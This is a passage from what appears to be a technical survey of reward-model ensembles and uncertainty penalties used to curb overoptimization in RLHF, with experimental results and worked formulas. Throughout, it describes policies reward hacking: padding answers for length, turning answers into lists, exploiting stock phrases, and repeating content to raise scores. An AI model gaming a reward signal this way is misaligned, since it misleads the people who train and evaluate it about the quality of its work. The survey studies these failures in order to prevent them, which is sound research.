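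Eisenstein and colleagues, who point out that such constants make the minimum and the median meaningless, add a term to the loss for each preference pair:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

where η is a small positive number. The new term is zero when the two scores lie equally far above and below zero. A model that scores a pair 12 and 10 can therefore lower its loss by scoring it 1 and −1 instead, which keeps the difference intact. Models that train on the same pairs are all pushed toward the same zero point, the midpoint between the two responses. (The published formula adds the squared term to a log-likelihood that training maximizes, evidently a sign error.) Models trained on ratings of individual responses don't need this correction, because the ratings themselves fix the zero point.

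Another solution is to subtract an average from each reward before taking the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this when applying the worst-case rule to several policies, each of which implies a reward through the probabilities it assigns to responses. The method subtracts each implied reward's average over responses to the same prompt, using data that policy was not trained on.

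### The founding experiment

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in RLHF. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The team used these labels to train Pythia reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, in ensembles of five. They ran the experiment both with the original labels and with 25% of them flipped. The members of each ensemble trained on the same data in different orders and started with different random weights in the final scoring layer.

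The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, which took roughly 700 GPU-hours of generating and scoring. The minimum and the variance penalty eliminated overoptimization over this range. The mean did too when the labels were correct, but it led to overoptimization when 25% were flipped. All three rules produced better final answers than the average single reward model, raising the gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with flipped ones.

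Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, which ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy close to its starting point and made it considerably worse. In a 10,000-step run with flipped labels and the smaller KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

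The team also measured how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which a policy that optimizes the mean moves toward responses on which the models disagree, and the penalty largely prevents this.

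The variance penalty worked about equally well over a range of λ, and a fifth model added little to an ensemble of four. The penalty's benefit over plain averaging depended on the optimization method. The next table shows how often the final policies beat those produced with a single reward model, according to the gold model, when 25% of labels were flipped.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
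|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounted for most of the improvement. In PPO, the disagreement penalty accounted for at least half of the improvement, and with the smallest reward models, averaging was hardly better than using a single model.

The experiment's conditions favored ensembles. The flipped labels were random, so they did not consistently reward length, formatting or any other artifact. Real raters can share a preference for longer answers, and every model trained on their choices may learn it. The experiment also counted any artifact that the gold model rewarded as quality.

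In one sample, the policies were asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty gave more coherent answers, but both got the location wrong. One put Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other put it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

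### How much caution is worth its cost

Later comparisons have been less favorable to the cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. In best-of-n the differences were small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum was generally worse, although it and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better than the others with smaller reward models on a summarization task.

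Afrin and Shihab also found no clear best rule for combining scores. They had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems, while using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty each gave 10.8%, one problem more. The test had little power to separate the rules because only 3% of the model's answers were correct. Ensembles beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average.

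The case for caution is stronger in long reinforcement learning runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average score from four evaluators of different model families kept rising while the policy's accuracy on math problems fell. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO, once on the lowest of several scores and once on the highest. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. On some tasks it improved more slowly at first but kept improving after the other policy had begun to decline. Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt usually has many good answers, so missing one does less harm than pursuing a bad one.

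They still consider the pure minimum too conservative, and mix it with the score of the model that reports the least uncertainty about its own judgment:

reward = w · (most confident model's score) + (1 − w) · (minimum score)

After 800 steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.4 points higher with w = 0.4 and 2.0 points higher with w = 0.6 than with the most confident model alone. However, the mixture can still favor an exploit if the most confident model overrates it. If the most confident model in the worked example were the one that gave the exploit 6.0, then at w = 0.4 the exploit would receive 2.64 and the honest answer 1.88.

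Taking the minimum also limits the damage when reward models fail completely. Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers and ran PPO for 200 steps. The policy deteriorated most when it trained on a single random score, less with the minimum of several, and least when every reward was zero. If the random numbers are normally distributed, the minimum of five has a standard deviation about a third lower than that of a single number, so the policy receives a weaker false signal.

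Average benchmark scores may understate this kind of benefit. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) studies the probability that tuning makes the policy worse. Its experiments use twenty reward estimates. Each serves as the reward in separate runs, with uncertainty calculated from the other nineteen, so an error in the reward cannot affect the estimate of its own reliability.

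### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate or are limits of one formula. They treat the reward r for a given response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble of k models, p gives each model's score a probability of 1/k. An imaginary adversary then replaces p with another distribution Q in order to lower the expected reward, but pays a price for moving away from p:

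effective reward = min over Q of [E_Q(r) + β · KL(Q ‖ p)]

E_Q(r) is the average reward under Q, and β is the price per nat. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the adversary's best choice is

Q(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / E_p[e^(−r/β)]

so it gives more weight to low scores. For this Q, the logarithm of Q(r)/p(r) is −r/β − log E_p[e^(−r/β)]. Averaging that under Q gives the KL divergence, and multiplying by β gives −E_Q(r) − β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]. The two E_Q(r) terms cancel, leaving

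effective reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

For the exploit with β = 1, the adversary puts 99.5% of the weight on the three models that the exploit did not fool. The average score under the new weights is 0.52 and the penalty for changing the weights is 0.49, which add up to 1.00 before rounding. Economists call the formula a certainty equivalent, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the sure amount that a risk-averse person would value as highly as the gamble.

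When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move any weight, and the effective reward is the mean. When β approaches zero, moving is free, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the effective reward is the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if p is a normal distribution, for which all the later terms are zero.

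Applying the formula to the worked example shows where the approximation fails:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Honest answer, full formula | Exploit, full formula | Exploit, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.21 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.00 | −0.55 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.92 | 0.52 | −28.02 |

The two versions nearly agree when β is large. When β is small, the variance penalty gives a reward far below 0.4, the lowest score from any of the five models, whereas the full formula never gives a reward below the lowest score. The variance penalty also treats high and low outliers alike. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 and scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 have the same mean and variance, so at λ = 0.5 both receive a reward of 1. The full formula gives 2.22 to the first set and 0.58 to the second, because only the second includes a score far below the rest, which may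 mean that the response is very bad.

The case for caution rests on the assumption that optimization will find the reward models' errors. Experiments on overoptimization support this assumption, but the derivation alone doesn't justify caution. If p were accurate and the goal were to maximize expected reward, the mean would be the right choice. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging it over p. That version rewards uncertainty, and at β = 1 it gives the exploit a score of 4.71.

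Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's coefficient as β, so that λ no longer needs tuning. Their paper contains no experiments, only an illustration with ten imaginary models, and the values in Coste and colleagues' work don't fit the suggestion well. A KL coefficient of 0.01 implies λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests. At λ = 50, even the honest answer in the worked example would lose half its reward over trivial disagreements, and the full formula would behave almost exactly like the minimum. Hahami and colleagues allow for a separate multiplier on β, but a developer would then have to tune the multiplier instead of λ. Best-of-n has no KL coefficient, so λ can't be derived this way there.

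For small ensembles, they recommend the variance penalty over the full formula, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. The variance is also hard to estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the typical relative error in the variance estimate with k models is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 10% for 201.

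## Cheaper ways to estimate or reduce reward uncertainty

Even an ensemble of five reward models takes a lot of memory and compute to run. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, their weights take up 70 gigabytes, and PPO also has to keep the policy and a frozen copy of the starting policy in memory. All five models must then score every response the policy generates. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports that with four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, scoring a batch took 4.04 times as long as with one model, and training took about four hours instead of one.

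Developers can use fewer resources than a full ensemble needs by having the models share most of their parameters, averaging several trained models into one, or estimating how reliable a single model's scores are. In the table, k is the number of models, M the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in the final layer that produces the score, and A the number in a small add-on called an adapter.

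| Method | Parameters | Passes through the main network | Gives a measure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) | k | Disagreement |
| Several linear heads | M + kL | 1 | Disagreement |
| Adapters (LoRA) | M + kL + kA | k | Disagreement |
| Averaged weights | M + L | 1 | Nothing |
| Distance or caution penalty | M + L, plus a small extra part | 1 | Unfamiliarity |

### Sharing most of the network

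The ensemble that takes the least compute has one encoder, the main network that produces the embedding, and several heads, which are linear layers that each compute a score from the embedding. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the embedding has 4,096 numbers, so each extra head adds only about 4,000 parameters.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and used the lowest of the three scores as the PPO reward. When scored by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the resulting policies were about as good as those trained with three separate reward models, and better than those trained with one. The shared model needed one pass over the preference data instead of three. The paper reports these results only as curves, averaged over three runs.

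But heads that share an encoder can disagree only to a limited extent. If an exploit and a good response have the same embedding, each head scores them equally. If the encoder were frozen, the training loss would also be convex in each head's weights, so all the heads would move toward the same solution. Their random initial differences would remain only in directions in which the training pairs don't vary. This holds only roughly because the encoder trains along with the heads, but it suggests that the heads disagree mainly about responses with unfamiliar features.

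Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ inside the encoder too. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one:

new weights = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own adapters and head. This design saves memory more than time, because the adapters change the network's activations, so each member needs its own forward pass.

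*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that adapters outperformed plain heads in ensembles of three built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters did poorly when the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards, so the team first trained the whole network with several heads, then trained the adapters on a second preference dataset. In best-of-n with n between 50 and 200, the ensemble of LoRA adapters did about as well as three separate models.

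With PPO, the LoRA ensemble gave the best results. Its policy scored 4.35 on MT-Bench and the linear-head policy scored 4.20, with reported uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be chance. The team reported that it could not run three separate models with PPO, but the table with these scores also lists 4.16 for separate models. The LoRA and linear-head ensembles used the mean score, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation made little difference.

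### Forcing adapters to differ

Adapters that start from the same network can end up nearly alike. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, counter this by stacking the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and adding a term to the training objective that rewards a high value of

nuclear norm / Frobenius norm

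The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose two members have one row each. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio rises to √2, or about 1.41. Dividing by the Frobenius norm ensures that larger weights alone don't raise the term.

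The ensemble had five members, whose adapters and heads together amounted to 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The diversity term raised the ensemble's accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0% on that model but did not improve it on a smaller one. The term's effect on disagreement between members was more useful. Without the term, disagreement rose rapidly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, which made it hard to tell good responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between about 50 and 100 nats. With the term, disagreement rose gradually as optimization continued.

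In a summarization task, a policy that optimized the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimized. Subtracting a penalty based on the standard deviation of the members' scores eliminated overoptimization across four random seeds. The policy's gold score rose even though its ensemble score fell. Coste and colleagues also found that, with PPO, penalizing disagreement between members improved on averaging alone.

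The diversity term makes the members' weights differ, but not necessarily their errors. Five adapters could respond to different combinations of input features and still all favor long answers. The preference loss also applies only to the members' average score, so no single member has to predict preferences well. Some of their disagreement may therefore reflect how training happened to divide the score among them rather than real uncertainty about a response.

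### Averaging the weights of several reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models and averages their weights into one. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually fails, because a feature that one network computes in one unit may sit in a different unit of the other. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained network keeps the units aligned and the weights close together. Let φ̄ be the average of the weights and δᵢ the difference between model i's weights and that average. For small differences,

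r(φ̄ + δᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · δᵢ

The δᵢ add up to zero, so averaging the left side over all the models leaves r(φ̄). The merged model therefore gives a response about the same score as the ensemble's mean. When Ramé and colleagues merged pairs of reward models, the merged model was at least as accurate on new data as the two originals were on average. Merging identical models would have no benefit, so the team varied the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and starting checkpoint between runs.

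Merging also reduces the memorization of wrong labels. In an experiment with 25% of the training labels swapped, merged models reproduced the wrong labels less often than ensembles that averaged the scores of the same models. The merged models were also more accurate on responses from new sources, by at most about two percentage points.

To explain this, the team analyzed a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. The feature's influence is proportional to pⱼ when scores are averaged, but to pⱼ² when weights are averaged, because weight averaging reduces the feature in both layers. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 30% learn another, the first has three times the influence of the second in an ensemble and nine times in a merged model. The features needed to memorize particular wrong labels tend to differ between runs, so merging suppresses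 them.

The same formula shows why merging should do little about artifacts. If raters prefer longer answers and every run learns this preference, p is 1 and the preference keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues compare their result to research on invariance, which treats a feature that predicts equally well in different environments as likely to be causal. But runs on the same preference data aren't different environments, so a feature they all learn may be an artifact of that data.

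The main experiments used a summarization task, with labels from a large PaLM model. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a merged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the same PaLM model. Merging more models delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. Going from six models to ten delayed it further without raising peak quality, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. The merged models also beat an ensemble that averaged scores, but resource limits kept that ensemble to two members.

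A later comparison was less favorable to WARM. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to compare policies trained on its own reward model, InfoRM, with policies trained on others. In all 16 combinations of base model and test set in the main tests, InfoRM's margin of wins over losses was larger against WARM than against an ordinary ensemble's mean score. This suggests that score averaging worked better than WARM in that setting, although the two were not compared directly.

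A merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Developers could keep the original models to measure disagreement, but they would then be running a full ensemble again.

### Splitting one model into experts and merging them

Fu and Xue create the models to be merged within a single training run. They begin with a mixture of experts, a network in which several parallel versions of a layer process the same input and a router decides which ones to use. The method has three steps:

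1. Copy each selected feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned language model eight times. One copy, the shared expert, is always active and contributes 75% of the layer's output. The router chooses two, four or six of the other seven to supply the remaining 25%.
2. Train this network on preference pairs.
3. Replace the eight experts with a weighted average of their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 75%, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets the other weights.

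The calibration probably has little effect, because it starts from equal weights and runs for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If it uses Adam, as Fu and Xue did to train the reward models, the largest of the seven weights could end up only about 4% greater than the smallest.

The merged model scored responses as fast as an ordinary reward model and took about two hours to train, half as long as the four-model ensemble. In a 3,000-step PPO run, merged models trained with four or six routed experts generally produced higher gold scores than four-model ensembles or WARM, but their scores still fell after peaking. The unmerged version with six routed experts generally kept improving throughout the run, so merging may have removed some protection against overoptimization.

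When GPT-4.1 nano judged the final policies, the six-expert version beat the ordinary reward model's policy in 36.4% of comparisons and lost in 21.3%. Against the ensemble's mean, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert version lost more often than it won. The ordinary reward model was a weak baseline, with below-chance accuracy (44.6%) on pairs testing helpfulness. Apart from the gold model, the largest reward model in these experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters.

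### Penalizing distance from familiar responses

A single reward model can also provide a warning sign when its internal representation of a response lies far from those of familiar responses. Miao and colleagues build InfoRM for this purpose. Its encoder adds random noise to a compressed representation of each response and, as in CausalRM, a loss term limits how much information the representation carries.

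They then collect responses from the policy before reinforcement learning and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. For a new response with representation s, the Mahalanobis distance from this group is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

and the policy receives the reward r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose that familiar responses have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A response that is 1 unit from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 1, but one that is only 0.5 units away along the second has a distance of 5.

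Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify reward hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. Across four base models, the flagged responses had much larger distances than the others. But outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking, so the penalty may not work if developers add it to an existing reward model.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty, followed by how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

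| Base model | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against no penalty | Helpfulness, against KL penalty | Harmlessness, against KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

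The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still showed signs of reward hacking late in training. On helpfulness, its main advantage was over the KL penalty, which limits changes in the probability of each word. The distance penalty lets a policy change its wording considerably if its responses stay close to familiar ones in InfoRM's representation. However, the experiment had no gold reward model, and GPT-4 both labelled the reward hacking and judged the policies.

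### The caution score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity by how badly a second network predicts the reward model's internal features. They adapt the idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers use the same kind of prediction error to reward an agent for exploring new situations. Here the error lowers the reward:

caution score = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

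adjusted reward = r(x, y) − λ · caution score

T is the output of one layer of the frozen reward model, and P is a small network trained to predict that output on ordinary responses from the policy. Training P requires prompts but no preference labels.

The team trained P on responses to grade-school math problems from GSM8K, then used it for best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on three test sets. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, where the KL divergence is at most 5.2 nats.

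| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model and caution score | Caution score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combination prevented most of the fall in accuracy and raised peak accuracy. On the two harder sets, the caution score did best without the reward model. Used alone, the score selects the response whose features are most predictable, so its success on those sets mainly shows how misleading the reward model's scores had become.

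Some of the benefit may come from detecting answers in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and the caution score moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't have the final number after a row of hash marks, as the instructions required. A short, correct answer to another problem was in the required format and rose from 976th to first.

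The method depended on the reward model's features. When P learned to predict a random network's output instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%, versus 81.0% for the standard method. Full-size versions of P roughly halved the prediction error but lowered accuracy at n = 512 from 81–82% to 78–80%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a powerful predictor also reconstructs the features of unfamiliar responses, which removes the signal that they are unfamiliar.

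### What disagreement and distance can each detect

Disagreement indicates how poorly the training data determine a response's score, whereas distance indicates how unlike familiar responses it is. A simple case shows the relationship. Suppose that several linear models use the same fixed features, with an average of zero, and that each is fitted by least squares to n ratings with independent noise of variance σ². For a response at Mahalanobis distance D from the training data, the variance of the models' scores is

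σ²D² / n

Disagreement between the models grows with distance but shrinks as the data increase. With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, their rewards for a response at a distance of 10 have a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the ratings consistently favor length, the models all learn to reward it by almost the same amount, so they give similar rewards even to an absurdly long answer. A distance penalty would still lower that answer's reward.

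| Response | Disagreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Strange text that only some models overrate | High | High |
| Very long answer that all models overrate | Low | High |
| Ordinary answer that some models misjudge because of noisy labels | High | Low |
| Ordinary answer with a stock phrase that all models favor | Low | Low |
| Excellent answer in an unfamiliar style | Varies | High |

Neither signal detects the stock phrase, which is a typical artifact. In the last row, distance also penalizes good responses for being new. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their disagreement penalty could similarly be too cautious.

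The uncertainty estimate also depends on which responses count as familiar. Miao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy's responses, and Yu and colleagues train their predictor on the policy's own samples. Neither method uses the responses that raters compared. If the starting policy already opens many answers with a stock phrase, that phrase counts as familiar even if the reward model badly misjudges it.

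## Do separately trained reward models make different mistakes?

An ensemble can catch only the errors its members don't share. Separately trained reward models make partly different mistakes, and they differ more when their base models were also pretrained in separate runs. But they share other errors, including several artifacts that policies readily exploit.

### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where the ensemble is wrong. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned each copy on its own random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries.

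They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to add to the training data. If disagreement marks gaps in what the ensemble has learned, adding the pairs that cause the most disagreement should raise accuracy faster than adding random pairs. Over 4,096 comparisons, this method had no significant advantage over random selection.

Gleave and Irving then measured the errors directly. They trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with the size of its error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error.

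Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were alike because they shared a base model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, but this also limits how much the members differ. They suggested pretraining several models separately but did not try it. They studied only summarization, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

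### Five pretrainings and five fine-tunings

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Only the random seed changed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks:

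- **TL;DR:** summarizing Reddit posts, with human preferences between summaries.
- **Helpfulness:** continuing a conversation as an assistant, with human preferences between replies.
- **XSum/NLI:** summarizing news articles, with a reward for statements that the article supports.

On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, their average accuracy on TL;DR was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation did not exceed 1.2 points for any task or size.

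Differences between the reward models appeared once they were used to select answers. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run but with a different fine-tuning seed gave those choices an average of 2.63, so about 11% of the apparent gain disappeared. With a different pretraining seed, the average fell to 2.35 and about 24% of the gain disappeared.

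The next table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer from 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. Random picks would match 1.6% and 3.1% of the time.

| Parameters | TL;DR, same pretraining | TL;DR, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 50.6% | 32.4% |
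| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 46.6% | 34.5% |

Models with different pretraining agreed less than models with the same pretraining at every size, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation. But changing only the fine-tuning seed also led to many different choices, especially in the largest models. As reinforcement learning on TL;DR continued, the reward models ranked the policy's summaries less similarly, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and when the models had different pretraining.

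### How much the extra diversity helps

A fine-tune ensemble combines five reward models from one pretraining run, and a pretrain ensemble combines one from each of five runs. The following table shows how often the answer with the highest average score, out of 64 samples for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness, beat an answer from the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model judged the results.

| Task and parameters | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
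|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row, scoring 1 to 4 points higher than fine-tune ensembles. A larger model can bring a similar benefit. On TL;DR, a single 3-billion-parameter model matched a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, but the ensemble did slightly better on Helpfulness.

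The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models on both tasks, but pretrain ensembles were significantly better than fine-tune ensembles only on TL;DR.

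PPO allows much more optimization pressure. This table gives the T5 judge's average score for TL;DR policies at three strengths of the KL penalty. Both kinds of ensemble used the mean score.

| Reward model | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million, fine-tune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million, pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
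| 770 million, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, fine-tune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million, pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion, single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion, fine-tune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion, pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

Separate pretraining mattered most at 770 million parameters, where only the pretrain ensemble kept improving under the weakest penalty. At 220 million, quality fell sharply with every kind of reward model, though least with the pretrain ensemble. At 3 billion, the two kinds of ensemble did equally well and neither showed a decline. However, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking at that size than the T5 judge did, and the win rates it gave fell as policies moved further from their starting point. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can evidently miss errors it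 shares with them.

On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped little and separate pretraining made almost no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Failures that no ensemble caught

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific kinds of reward hacking in policies trained against pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter models, using the mean score:

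- In Helpfulness, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data.
- In TL;DR, summaries doubled in length. The longest stretch of text that they shared with the original post also doubled.
- In XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple check of the preference data would not have predicted the first failure. The failure also varied across the ensemble, since only three of the five policies trained against a single member reached about 50% lists. A more cautious rule than the mean might have limited it, but the analysis did not test one. Length and missing numbers are clearer cases of shared error, because all five policies drifted in the same direction.

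Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles show uncertainty mainly near the decision boundary, where two answers seem about equally good. Far from the training data, all the members can extend the same pattern and give the same wrong answer.

Suppose five reward models have learned to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every extra 100 tokens. They compare a short answer with one that is 100 tokens longer but whose content is worth one point less. The longer answer's lead ranges from −0.10 to +0.10, so the models disagree about which answer is better. If the policy pads the longer answer until it is 1,000 tokens longer than the short one, without improving its content, its lead ranges from 8 to 10. The spread is ten times as wide, but every model now prefers the padded answer. Taking the minimum still gives it a lead of 8, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 deducts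 only 0.25 from its average lead of 9.

### Why Coste and colleagues found fewer failures

Coste and colleagues largely eliminated overoptimization with ensembles whose members all shared a base model. Two differences in their experiment may explain this result.

Their labels came from a gold reward model, with some flipped at random. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human preferences for TL;DR and Helpfulness. Human raters can pass the same bias on to every ensemble member, which random flips are unlikely to do.

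The two teams also measured the trade-off between reward and KL divergence differently. Coste and colleagues recorded both throughout a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence. It may therefore not have fully exploited the reward model's errors.

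The labels are probably the more important difference, since Coste and colleagues' ensembles held up even in the 10,000-step run.

### What averaging converges to

The result that Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved for errors that average out to zero is one case of a broader theorem about growing ensembles. The theorem concerns an ideal policy that exactly maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β. Such a policy gives each response a probability proportional to

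starting probability · e^(r(x, y)/β)

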